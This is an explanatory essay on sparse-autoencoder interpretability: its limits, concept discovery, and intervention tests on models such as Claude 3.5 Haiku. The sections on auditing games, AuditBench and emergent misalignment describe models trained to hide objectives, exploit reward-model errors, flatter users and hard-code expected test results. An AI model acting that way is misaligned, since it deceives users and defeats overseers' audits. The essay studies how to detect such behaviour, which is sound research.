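The SAE helps most in producing hypotheses that differ from one another, which raises the count. Its advantage in overall prediction was smaller, and on Yelp HypoGeniC predicted ratings slightly better. But one of HypoGeniC's best Yelp hypotheses was "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which almost restates the rating. HypotheSAEs found more specific complaints, such as food poisoning and dishonest business practices.

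An ablation of the method also shows that discovery is possible without a sparse dictionary, though it was less productive on these data. When Movva and colleagues skipped the SAE and selected entries of the text vectors directly, 30 of 60 hypotheses were still significant, and average predictive performance hardly changed (0.706 against 0.717 with the SAE). The SAE mainly made the selected items easier to describe accurately.

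Some of the findings also added to earlier research. Movva and colleagues generated 100 hypotheses from the Congress data, and 33 were significant. Of those 33, 28 remained significant after the researchers controlled for a published list of 300 phrases typical of Republican or Democratic speakers.

### Why errors do little harm here

The descriptions inherit any flaws in the SAE that suggested them, but the final test does not use the SAE. This is central to Peng and colleagues' argument. Once a researcher has named a concept, a person or a language model can label the texts for it directly, without the feature's activations.

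If a feature for surprise in headlines is inactive on some surprising headlines because a more specific feature absorbs them, the reader who marks the texts will still include those headlines. If the description is wrong and the feature responds to something else, the test still applies to the description as written, which may fail or may be true of the texts even though it misdescribes the feature. An SAE classifier lacks this protection because every text on which the feature is wrongly inactive is an error in the final result.

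Inaccurate descriptions lose some of the predictive value of good features. On the Yelp data, Movva and colleagues generated ten descriptions for each of 20 features and compared the most accurate with the least accurate. The most accurate descriptions explained 76 per cent of the variance in ratings, and the least accurate explained 61 per cent. One feature seemed to concern disputes over bills and refunds, and that description predicted ratings, but a vaguer one about management responding to a problem did not.

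Marking the texts can't recover a concept that the SAE didn't capture. On the headlines, a regression on all the SAE features scored 0.08 lower in AUROC than one on the original vectors, so the SAE had lost information about clicks before any features were selected. The test also depends on GPT-4o-mini, which marked the texts and had also helped to choose the descriptions. If it consistently misreads a phrase, the error affects both steps. People could check a sample of its marks without knowing anything about SAEs.

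### From texts to the inside of a model

Peng and colleagues extend this safeguard to language models. They write that checking whether a supposed addition feature is active during addition is as easy as checking whether a concept in headlines is associated with clicks, but the two checks are less similar than this suggests.

People can check claims about headlines, or about what a model writes, by reading the texts, without using a sparse dictionary. For example, Peng and colleagues cite a study that used SAE features to compare two sizes of the open model OLMo 2 and found that the larger one was better at using archaic spellings such as "wood" for "would". Anyone can test this by reading the two models' outputs.

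However, whether a feature is active during addition is a fact about the dictionary and can't be checked without it. The feature that researchers mistook for "sum ends in 5" in Claude 3.5 Haiku was also active during addition, so it would have passed this check. People also can't read an activation vector and label it for "Texas" the way they can label a headline for surprise. The question about the state containing Dallas doesn't include the word "Texas", and the claim is that the model supplies it internally.

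Naming the concept still helps, because researchers can then test for it without the SAE, as in the headline study. A researcher who suspects that the model represents a city's state can collect questions about cities in many states, label each with the right answer, and train a linear probe on the original activations. But the probe tests only whether the information is present, not whether the model uses it. In the rhyme-planning and addition cases, which Peng and colleagues count among the successes of discovery, the important claim is about use, and the evidence for it comes from interventions. If researchers intervene along the dictionary's own directions, the test depends on the dictionary again. The distinction between known and unknown concepts therefore explains where SAEs are likely to be useful, but not how easily researchers can verify what they find.

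### When the dictionary seems to lack the concept

The negative results might still count against using SAEs for discovery. In an online exchange with Marks, first author of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, a member of the DeepMind team wrote that "a gap implies failure to find the right concepts", either because harmful intent is not a real concept for the model or because the SAEs are poor. This researcher would have accepted slightly worse performance, but not a large gap. If a dictionary lacks a concept that a simple probe finds easily, it probably lacks others that nobody has thought to probe for.

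Earlier in the exchange, Marks had argued that experiments of this kind do not test whether SAEs represent a model's concepts crisply and completely, since even a perfect dictionary might not produce classifiers that hold up better on unfamiliar prompts. He thought the DeepMind team had instead tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which is a claim about classification, not SAEs. Another commenter pointed out that the model's own concept may be close to harmful intent as the test data define it, but not identical. A dictionary that captured the model's concept would then describe the model correctly but do worse on the test. Predicting whether the model will refuse a request would be a fairer test, since the model's own concept should matter more there.

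These objections weaken the inference from the gap, but a second result from Smith and colleagues is harder to dismiss. They trained a linear probe, with no limit on the number of features, on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation. On prompts like those in training, it did almost as well as a probe on the original activations. On the unfamiliar prompts, its score was lower than that probe's by 0.048 with the standard SAEs and by 0.039 with the ones they had trained further on chat data. The classifier's sparsity can't be the cause, so the reconstruction must have lost or distorted something the probe needed. Still, most of the information about harmful intent survived.

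A more direct way to measure how much a dictionary misses is to check it against a long list of known concepts. Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) did this for a vision model in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs without labels, then looked for features that matched the categories in a set of annotated scenes, such as "person" and "toilet". For 26 per cent of the categories, the standard SAE had a feature that passed a fairly lenient accuracy threshold, compared with 8 per cent for principal component analysis, an older method for finding the main directions of variation in data. A different SAE design reached about 40 per cent.

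SAEs were much better than the older methods at finding concepts nobody had specified, but they still had no adequate single feature for most of the categories. Beattie and colleagues also ranked features by how well they separated similar-looking butterfly subspecies, and this turned up wing traits that experts already use to tell them apart. They chose known traits because they would have had no ground truth for a new one, and they leave the search for unknown phenomena to future work.

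## Whether sparse dictionaries find what targeted methods miss

If dictionaries are good at discovering unknown concepts, they should reveal things about language models that other methods miss. Whether they do depends on what "unknown" means. Peng and colleagues mean an unknown answer to a question that a researcher already has. Safety researchers often hope to find unknown unknowns, which are properties of a model that nobody had thought to ask about. A model may also rely on distinctions for which people have no concept or word.

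A dictionary is best suited to a question whose answer is unknown, because the question gives the researcher a way to filter the features. Some filter is necessary. A person who spent one minute on each of the 30 million features in the largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku would need about 250 working years. A language model reads faster, but it still needs instructions about which features to report.

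A dictionary can also help researchers find behaviours they didn't think to look for, provided that they filter its features broadly. For example, they can list all the features that are more active in a new model than in the old one. They don't need to choose a behaviour in advance to do this, but they still have to recognise the important features in a list of mostly dull differences.

Concepts that nobody has yet are the hardest case. The dictionary might contain a direction for such a concept, but a person or a language model would label it in existing words after reading the texts on which it is active. The label would probably be vague, so the concept would be hard to tell from an artifact, since many artifacts also get vague labels. A dictionary leaves people to name and describe what was previously unexplained, which Beattie and colleagues write is often part of scientific discovery.

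### A game with a hidden objective

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and people who don't know what it is try to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and three of the four teams found the hidden objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model acquired its objective. Its training data included made-up documents about a supposed Oxford study of reward models, the models that score a chatbot's answers during training. According to these documents, all reward models share 52 odd preferences, such as liking recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and hide that it was doing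 so.

Three teams succeeded, but that doesn't show what SAEs contributed, because success depended heavily on access to the training data. Later experiments replaced the human teams with language model agents, which can repeat the game many times with different tools. In one 2025 study, agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed when the SAE's training data lacked the made-up documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that the SAE may have worked mainly as a complicated way of searching the training data.

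One test used an SAE trained only on generic text. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting errors in reward models, not merely that it behaved oddly. The SAE did not reliably raise the agent's success rate with any combination of tools. It had features for individual preferences, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

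Two other methods did better. One was a natural language autoencoder, a pair of language models trained to describe an activation in words and rebuild it from the description. Agents using it could find the root cause without any training data. The comparison somewhat favours this tool, because the researchers who ran the test also developed it, and because it started as a copy of the model under study, which had been trained on the made-up documents. The SAE had no comparable source of information.

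The other method was a plain search of the training data, which depended on a good guess about where to look. Agents that could search only the pretraining data often queried "reward model" or something similar and found the documents almost immediately. Agents that could search all the training data did worse, because they expected the problem to come from the later stages of training and mostly searched there.

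### Fourteen hidden behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues compared auditing tools on a much larger set of models. They fine-tuned Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents that described it, and combined each of these with two methods of training the model not to confess, which produced 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times for every combination of model and tool, and counted a run as successful if any of the ten guesses was right.

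With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The most effective tools used a second language model to write many varied prompts for the model under study. The best of these tools had that model continue raw text outside the usual chat format, and with it the agent succeeded in 58.0 per cent of runs. When the agent had to write such prompts itself, it did no better than with conversation alone.

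SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. The SAE tool recorded activations on 50 general prompts, listed the 50 most active features at each token, and dropped the tokens whose features had no common theme. Searching for questions nobody has asked requires a broad filter like this one, which doesn't assume any particular behaviour.

The SAE did help in one case that Sheshadri and colleagues studied in detail. The model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with conversation alone and in 8 with the SAE, because features for AI governance and criticism of government prompted it to ask about AI policy. But it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about an activation, and in 15 runs with each of two of the prompt-writing tools.

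Some of the failures may be due to the agents. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The SAE tool gave the agents a useful clue, a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but they asked general questions about puzzles and coding instead. A more capable agent, or a person, might have used the clue. The benchmark therefore measures how well a particular agent uses a dictionary, and may understate how useful the dictionary could be. It also had no tool that read the model's own neurons, so it can't show whether a dictionary improves on them.

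Auditing games and benchmarks with planted behaviours mainly test how well a method searches for something that a person can already describe in a sentence. Whoever plants the behaviour also writes the scoring rule to match. AuditBench counts only the planted behaviour, so an agent that found a real but unplanted quirk of Llama 3.3 could still fail the run. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that such quirks complicate the scoring. Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's activity.

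Conversation can also reveal behaviours that nobody planted. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* describes an agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations with a model in parallel. The agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, as well as behaviours that Anthropic describes in the Claude 4 system card (the report a developer publishes about a new model), including a state the company calls "spiritual bliss".

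### Persona features

A better case for dictionaries comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow bad task makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025 that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, gave malicious answers to ordinary questions after they had fine-tuned it to write insecure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used an SAE to find out why. Their method had four steps:

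1. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations from pretraining text.
2. They ran the model on 44 prompts that tend to elicit misaligned answers, before and after fine-tuning it on bad advice, and kept the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most.
3. They steered the original model with each of these features and kept the 10 that caused the most misalignment without making more than 10 per cent of answers incoherent.
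4. They steered the misaligned models in the opposite direction, which reduced the misalignment.

Wang and colleagues called the feature with the strongest effect the "toxic persona" feature. It was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and was also active on jailbreaks that ask a chatbot to play a role. Steering with it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. Several of the other features concerned sarcasm. Wang and colleagues propose that the model learned many personas during pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthened the ones that would give such advice.

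The researchers already knew about the misbehaviour they were trying to explain, and they had prompts that elicited it and an automatic grader that recognised it. Wang and colleagues describe this as a relatively straightforward case for an audit. They also tried a broader filter, which used only the fine-tuning data and none of the misalignment prompts. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 features that rose most. Someone who didn't know the model was misaligned might well have noticed the label "toxic persona" when reading through those 100. This filter comes closer to finding a problem nobody suspected, but the step that tested each feature's effect still relied on the known prompts.

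Wang and colleagues' filter kept only features that had become more active, so it also excluded any that fine-tuning had suppressed. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on four open models. They found that fine-tuning strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant.

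A simpler method, reading a model's written reasoning, could have suggested the persona explanation. Wang and colleagues also trained reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, by rewarding them for incorrect responses. These models sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT" in their reasoning. This method wouldn't work for GPT-4o, which doesn't write out its reasoning in this way.

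A contrast vector could probably have found the direction in GPT-4o. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), earlier work had shown that independently trained misaligned models converge on nearly the same direction in activation space. If so, subtracting a model's average activations before fine-tuning from those afterwards should give roughly that direction. The paper also extracts the relevant subspace before any misaligned version of the model exists. But it appeared a year after Wang and colleagues' work, when people already knew that personas were worth looking for.

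The dictionary did offer more detail than one direction would. Models fine-tuned on obviously wrong advice had a more active "sarcasm in fiction" feature and gave more satirical answers. Models fine-tuned on subtly wrong advice had a more active "understatement" feature instead. Wang and colleagues also report that they made progress more quickly with SAEs than with simpler methods. Their report is useful because they tried both, but it is not a measured comparison.

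One finding suggests that a feature can give early warning of a problem that a targeted test misses. When 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data was bad, the toxic persona feature was substantially more active, but the models still scored zero on the misalignment test. They scored above zero only when the share of bad data was larger. However, the researchers already knew which feature to watch, and a contrast vector for the same persona might have worked as well.

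The ten features also include one that may represent a concept people lack. It strongly affected misalignment, but its label, "misc. fiction/narration", hardly explains why. The feature might track something that has no name, or it might combine several unrelated things. Steering can't distinguish between these possibilities, since either kind of feature could change the model's answers.

### Comparing what models write

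Researchers can also use a dictionary to compare two models without looking inside either of them. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) give the models' answers to a third model, the reader, and record which of the reader's SAE features are active on each answer. They then look for features that are active much more often on one model's answers than on the other's. A language model turns these features into at most ten hypotheses, and another checks every answer for the hypothesised property.

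Jiang and colleagues used an SAE to compare how xAI's Grok-4 and nine other leading models answered 1,000 chat prompts. Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions 20 percentage points more often than the other models and invited further interaction 46 points more often. As a baseline, they asked a language model to read pairs of answers and propose differences. The SAE's hypotheses described larger differences on average, and the baseline cost two to eight times as much.

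*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) repeated the comparison with an improved version of the language model method. It tested both methods on three pairs of models, using 1,000 prompts from real users to generate hypotheses and 500 others to check them. The methods were about equally good at finding differences that held up on the new prompts, and three language models rated their hypotheses about equally interesting. This undermines the claim that SAEs find bigger differences, since that result seems to depend on how good the baseline is. It has less bearing on the claim that SAEs are cheaper.

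The hypotheses differed in style. A preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used tables in 13.9 per cent of its answers, compared with 0.7 per cent for the stable version. The language model method reported that the preview "uses tables to present organized and structured information", while the SAE method reported more pipe and hyphen characters, which form tables in plain text. The SAE was better at detecting an increase in mathematical notation. In another pair of models, fine-tuning had cut the average answer from 496 tokens to 68, and only the language model method detected the change. An SAE that describes one token at a time is probably poorly suited to detecting answer length.

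Both methods missed the planted behaviour in one test. The model's developers had trained it to assume that its user was female, but this assumption almost never appeared in its answers to the general prompts, so no method that reads only those answers could have found it. Kempf and colleagues think that access to the model's activations might have revealed it. A dictionary trained on the model's own activations should have an advantage in such a case, but they did not test one.

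The best example of a search that didn't start from a specific question is Jiang and colleagues' study of Tulu 3, an open model with public training data. They searched 10,000 training examples for prompt features that often occurred with response features. The dictionary had 61,521 labelled features, which makes about 1.9 billion possible pairs. To narrow these down, they looked for pairs that often occurred together but had labels with dissimilar meanings, which roughly defines a surprising pair without naming a topic.

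One result linked maths, lists and LaTeX in prompts to "hope" in responses. The researchers read the examples and found that many answers to maths problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". They then tested Tulu 3 on new prompts and found that it had learned to use the phrase, especially for problems that had several parts and mentioned a character. It also used the phrase on some coding questions. A related model without this training never used it. The researchers' language model baseline had not found the connection.

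A simpler method might have found it, though. Counting repeated phrases in the responses would probably have revealed "I hope it is correct", which came from a formatting instruction that Tulu 3's developers had already described in their paper. The phrase's spread to coding questions seems to have been previously unknown, but the researchers discovered that by testing the model. The dictionary contributed by directing their attention to a pattern that nobody was looking for.

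### Starting from the transcript

Anthropic uses SAEs in the safety assessments it publishes in system cards. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) explains that its researchers typically start with a transcript in which the model has already done something concerning, then inspect the features that were active to help explain the behavior.

Even then, a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of which concern grammar or particular words. For the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, researchers used contrasting prompts, a targeted method, to isolate the relevant features from the dictionary.

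One proposed remedy is to average the activations over a whole turn and train an SAE on the averages. In one conversation, the assistant was asked for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9 and wrongly answered 95. The most active features of an ordinary SAE were about arithmetic and digits, while the most active feature of the turn-averaged SAE was about incorrect answers to number puzzles. A language model chose the turn-averaged features as the better description of a turn 77 per cent of the time. But when the task was to identify one turn among ten, the turn-averaged features gave the correct turn 74 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for the ordinary features, which often contain specific words from the text.

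None of this shows whether the researchers learned more from the features than from the transcript. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Would This Change Your Answer?* that most case studies in system cards don't include a comparison with someone who only reads the transcript. They built such a comparison, using a system that sampled 30 answers from a model on each of many prompts. A language model flagged any unexpected behaviour, and an agent then edited the prompt to see which edits changed how often the behaviour occurred.

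The results were used to test a second agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, which read a transcript and predicted whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. Some predictors could also query the model's activations five times with an SAE, an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder. None of the three tools improved the predictions. This held for the two models studied and for predictors from three model families.

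Karvonen and colleagues found that the tools usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other. Both were usually visible in the transcript anyway. The researchers caution that most of these behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes, and that tools might do better on more sophisticated ones. The full paper, *Would this change your answer?* (2026), defines an explanation as a claim about behaviour that such experiments can test, not as an account of the model's internal computation, so the experiment doesn't test whether SAEs help to explain that computation.

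Their data collection system found thousands of unexpected behaviours by having a language model read answers, without a dictionary or a list of things to look for. Reading answers is therefore a serious competitor to SAEs even when nobody has specified a concept, though it can't find a property that never shows up in the answers.

### What an empty search shows

A dictionary is also least likely to contain the rarest concepts. A concept present at one token in a million contributes a millionth as much to the average training loss as an equally strong concept present at every token, so when the number of features is limited, training tends to assign them to common concepts first. The artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues showed the same pattern.

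This helps to explain why the generic SAE in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' auditing game lacked a feature for reward model errors, which ordinary text rarely discusses. Training the SAE on the right documents can solve the problem, but only if someone already knows which documents matter. A concept that a model has pieced together from hints in many documents would be harder still to find, because no single document states it.

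Developers can also remove features from a dictionary. Jiang and colleagues found labels for only 61,521 of the 65,536 features in their reader model's SAE, and they think this may be because its developer, Goodfire, had removed many harmful features. Sheshadri and colleagues used Goodfire's SAE for the same layer of the same model to search for hidden behaviours. If the missing features concerned deception or manipulation, their audit lacked some of the features most useful for that search.

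For these reasons, a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that there is nothing to find. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has some hidden behaviour, and that the search would detect it 35 per cent of the time, roughly the AuditBench agent's success rate with conversation alone. If the search never gives false alarms and finds nothing, the auditor should lower the estimate only to about 7 per cent. For a behaviour that nobody planted, the auditor doesn't know the detection rate, so even this adjustment would be a guess.

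## Testing a finding on the original model

A finding from a search is still a hypothesis, and researchers usually test it by intervening on the original model. They also usually point to this test when critics say that sparse dictionaries are inaccurate, arguing that a bad dictionary may suggest a false hypothesis, but the original model will then fail to behave as the hypothesis predicts.

### The defence in steps

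The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The decomposition only suggests the hypothesis.
2. The intervention edits the original model's activations and keeps whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct.
3. The original model's own layers compute the result of the edit.
4. If the hypothesis came from an artifact, the edit would be unlikely to produce the effect that the hypothesis predicts.
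5. Therefore, when the predicted effect appears, it supports the hypothesis, however large the reconstruction error.

If this is right, some of the worst figures for transcoders don't matter to the test. The replacement model for the 18-layer research model matches the original on only half of the test prompts, but this kind of intervention doesn't involve running the replacement model.

The premise about artifacts does most of the work, and how well it holds depends on the prediction. Let *H* be the hypothesis and *E* the predicted effect. Bayes' rule gives

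$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}$$

Suppose a researcher gives a hypothesis even odds and thinks a predicted effect would appear 80 per cent of the time if the hypothesis were true. If the effect would appear only 5 per cent of the time if the hypothesis were false, observing it raises the probability of the hypothesis to 94 per cent. If it would appear 60 per cent of the time otherwise, observing it raises the probability only to 57 per cent. Predicting that the model's answer will change to Sacramento is like the first case, while predicting that the model will become less confident in its answer is closer to the second, because many kinds of damage would have that effect.

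Researchers tested features this way before attribution graphs existed. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and found a feature that was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held it at ten times its maximum activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Another feature was active on many kinds of programming errors. Forcing it to a high value on correct code made the model invent an error message, and forcing it to a large negative value on faulty code made the model predict the output the code would have produced without the fault. The researchers had labelled both features by reading texts that activated them, but they ran the bridge test and the correct-code test in contexts where the features were inactive. A wrong label would have been unlikely to predict such specific behaviour.

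### Omission and misalignment

A small example shows what it means to keep the unexplained remainder. Suppose that an activation is (3, 4, 1) and that the dictionary has two features, one writing along the first entry and one along the second. Their activations are 3 and 4, so the reconstruction is (3, 4, 0) and the reconstruction error is (0, 0, 1). A researcher now flips the first feature from 3 to −3. The edited activation is

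$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (a'-a)\,\mathbf{d} = (3,4,1) - 6\,(1,0,0) = (-3,4,1)$$

where *a* is the feature's old activation, *a*′ the new one and **d** its direction. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes interventions in the same terms: the researcher sets a target value for a feature, and the model's internal state changes as if the feature had taken that value. The error does not appear in the formula. The 1 in the third entry is still there after the edit, and later layers can use it as before.

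Some studies instead replace the activation with its reconstruction and edit that, which here gives (−3, 4, 0). To avoid mistaking the damage from the lost entry for an effect of the feature, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares the edited run with one on the unedited reconstruction, (3, 4, 0). This control is sensible, but it works fully only if later layers treat the reconstruction and the error separately. For example, a later neuron might add the first and third entries, subtract 3.5, and replace negative results with zero. On the original activation its value is 0.5, and flipping the first feature switches it off. On the reconstruction its value is already 0, so the flip changes nothing, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the feature doesn't matter to this neuron. Keeping the error in the activation during the edit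 avoids this problem.

Now suppose that the dictionary learned a slightly wrong direction for the first feature, (0.8, 0, 0.6). Its best-fitting activation is 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6, which is again 3. The reconstruction is (2.4, 4, 1.8) and the error is (0.6, 0, −0.8). The error has length 1, exactly as before, so the reconstruction error can't tell the two dictionaries apart. But flipping the feature now gives

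$$(3,4,1) - 6\,(0.8,0,0.6) = (-1.8,\,4,\,-2.6)$$

The first entry has changed by less than the researcher intended, and the third, which the label doesn't mention, has moved from 1 to −2.6. If the first entry stood for the state a city is in and the third for something else the model uses, any change in the output could be due to either. The researcher has kept the error vector, as the defence requires, but this doesn't help because the edit is in the wrong direction.

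The defence therefore works well when the dictionary lacks something, and less well when a feature's direction mixes the intended concept with something else. Feature absorption produces such mixtures. For example, the "short" feature also wrote part of the model's "starts with S" direction. Some of the partly random dictionaries of Korznikov and colleagues matched fully trained ones at causal editing, which is a further reason for caution.

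A transcoder's units can differ from the model's, as a replication by the interpretability company Goodfire illustrates. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* examines a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a later year. Earlier work had found neurons in the model that suppress years before the starting year and promote years after it. The CLT's most influential features were related to the task, and many were active just before the larger numbers in a sequence. But one of the strongest promoted roughly the same years whatever the starting year, so it could favour 62 as the end of a war that began in 90. Another wrote to the output only when the starting year was between 6 and 14.

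Several such features together could still compute the right answer, and Goodfire notes that it measured each feature in isolation. Goodfire also chose the features from a single prompt, which favours features specific to years near 11. Even so, a researcher who edited one of these features would change a part of the comparison that the known neurons don't separate in this way.

### Constrained patching

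A CLT feature is harder to edit than a single activation because it writes to many layers. Ameisen and colleagues explain that adding the feature's direction at each of these layers as the model runs can count the same effect twice. Suppose a feature writes to layers 2 and 3, and layer 3's output in the original model depends partly on layer 2's. If the researcher adds the feature's contribution at layer 2, layer 3's output will change in response, so adding the feature's contribution at layer 3 as well counts that change twice.

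Their solution is constrained patching. They first run the model normally and record every MLP output. For each layer in a chosen range, they then compute the output that the edit calls for,

$$\tilde{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \mathbf{y}^{\ell} + (a'-a)\,\mathbf{d}^{\ell}$$

where **y**^ℓ is the recorded output of layer ℓ and **d**^ℓ is what the feature writes there. They run the model again with the MLPs in that range held at these values. The layers inside the range can't react to the edit, so nothing counts twice. After the last layer of the range, the original MLPs run freely on whatever reaches them.

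The researcher has to decide where the range of layers ends. If it extended to the last layer, every MLP output would be fixed in advance and the experiment would test nothing. Ameisen and colleagues typically try several end points and use the one with the largest effect, which raises questions about how to interpret the result. They also describe iterative patching, which recomputes the features inside the range so that they can react to the edit. This captures more of the feature's total effect according to the replacement model. But it requires encoding and decoding again at each layer, so the dictionary's errors can accumulate, and they consider it less suitable for checking a graph.

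Constrained patching satisfies the premise that the remainder is kept, because the recorded output **y**^ℓ includes everything the CLT missed. But several parts of the experiment still depend on the dictionary and on the assumptions of the graph built from it.

The direction of the edit comes from the dictionary, so it may be misaligned, as described above. The experiment also fixes the attention patterns at their values from the unedited run, as the graph does. So the original layers do not compute the whole result. If suppressing a feature would make the model attend to a different word, the experiment leaves out that part of the effect.

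Researchers also measure many downstream effects with the dictionary's own features, and these tests can succeed almost automatically. If a researcher changes a source feature's activation by δ and holds everything else between it and a target feature fixed, the target's input changes by δ*w*, where *w* is the weight already in the graph. This is because the experiment multiplies the same two sets of dictionary vectors that researchers used to draw the edge. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that tests of direct effects between features are almost certain to succeed, and are guaranteed to if the intervention's range of layers ends where the target feature reads its input.

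If the graph contains a chain in which feature A activates feature B, B activates C, and C promotes some word, then suppressing A will reduce B more or less by arithmetic. The experiment tests whether C and the word's probability also fall, which depends on the original model's layers. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues treat effects on the model's output as the most important evidence. The output is a set of probabilities for the next token, and it is the only part of the result that a researcher can read without the dictionary's encoder or feature labels.

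### From Texas to California

The Dallas experiments look stronger as a set than the "Sacramento" result does alone. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed each group of features in the graph in turn by setting the features' activations to negative multiples of their original values. Suppressing the "Dallas" features reduced the activity of the "Texas" features but hardly affected those that promote naming a capital. Suppressing the features for the word "capital" did the reverse. Some of this pattern may be the automatic agreement just described, depending on the layers involved.

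The effects on the output don't have that problem, and they match each group's role in the graph. Claude 3.5 Haiku named other state capitals when the "Dallas" features were suppressed, and gave answers that weren't capitals when the "say a capital" features were suppressed. An edit that simply broke the model would be unlikely to make it ignore one half of the question while still responding to the other.

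The researchers found a group of "California" features by running the same analysis on a prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". They activated this group to get "Sacramento", an answer that random guessing among the 50 state capitals would produce about one time in 50. They got similar results with other places, but needed a stronger edit when the replacement wasn't a US state.

The researchers also fixed their labels and groups before they measured any effects, so they couldn't keep adjusting a group until it passed the test.

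This is good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses something that tracks the state. The reconstruction error does little to weaken it. Misalignment is a greater concern, since the "California" directions might also directly raise the probability of words connected with California.

### Planning a rhyme

The rhyme experiments illustrate discovery better, because the researchers expected a different result. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The attribution graph contained features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had begun the second line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to wait until the end of the line to choose a word that rhymed and made sense.

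*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku used features for possible rhyming words to plan a line of poetry. Suppressing the "rabbit" features led the model to end the line with other rhyming words, such as "habit". Suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" while activating a feature for "green", taken from another poem, made it likely to end the line with "green". The same edit at any token other than the line break had no effect on the last word. This control is useful because a direction that simply made the model more likely to say "green" should have worked at other positions too.

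According to the graph, the plan would also affect the words in the middle of the line, because the "rabbit" features promoted comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed those features and let the model write the whole line again, it changed the sentence to fit its new ending, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". They then activated the features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word in 70 per cent of cases.

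That figure measures how often the model follows an inserted plan, not how often it plans on its own. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. The model may not always plan, or the CLT may lack features for some of the words. The experiments don't distinguish these explanations.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) also object, in *What's the plan?*, that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one model that outside researchers can't examine. Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen, the first author of *Circuit Tracing*, studied planning in open models in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. They call a behaviour planning only if the model has an internal representation of a future word that causes it both to produce that word (forward planning) and to write a context that suits the word (backward planning).

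Their simplest task needs a plan only one word ahead. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should continue with "an" if it is going to say "accountant". The largest model, Qwen-3 14B, usually got such cases right, while the smallest always chose the commoner "a". In the attribution graphs, features for "accountant" activated features that promote the right article. The researchers ran three checks:

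- They set the planning features to zero on prompts that a model had answered correctly, and multiplied them by five on prompts that it had got wrong. The first edit reduced the probability of the right article and the second raised it, but almost only where the right answer was "an".
- They made the same edits to randomly chosen features. Setting these to zero sometimes did harm, but multiplying them never improved performance.
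- They boosted the planning features while holding all other features fixed. The effect was much weaker, and it reduced performance as often as it improved it.

The last check matters most for the defence because it tests whether the "accountant" direction merely overlaps with the direction for the word "an". If it did, the boost would have worked even with everything else fixed, but it worked mostly through later features, as the graph suggested. Improving the model is also a harder test than damaging it, since a random edit can easily make a model worse but is unlikely to correct its grammar.

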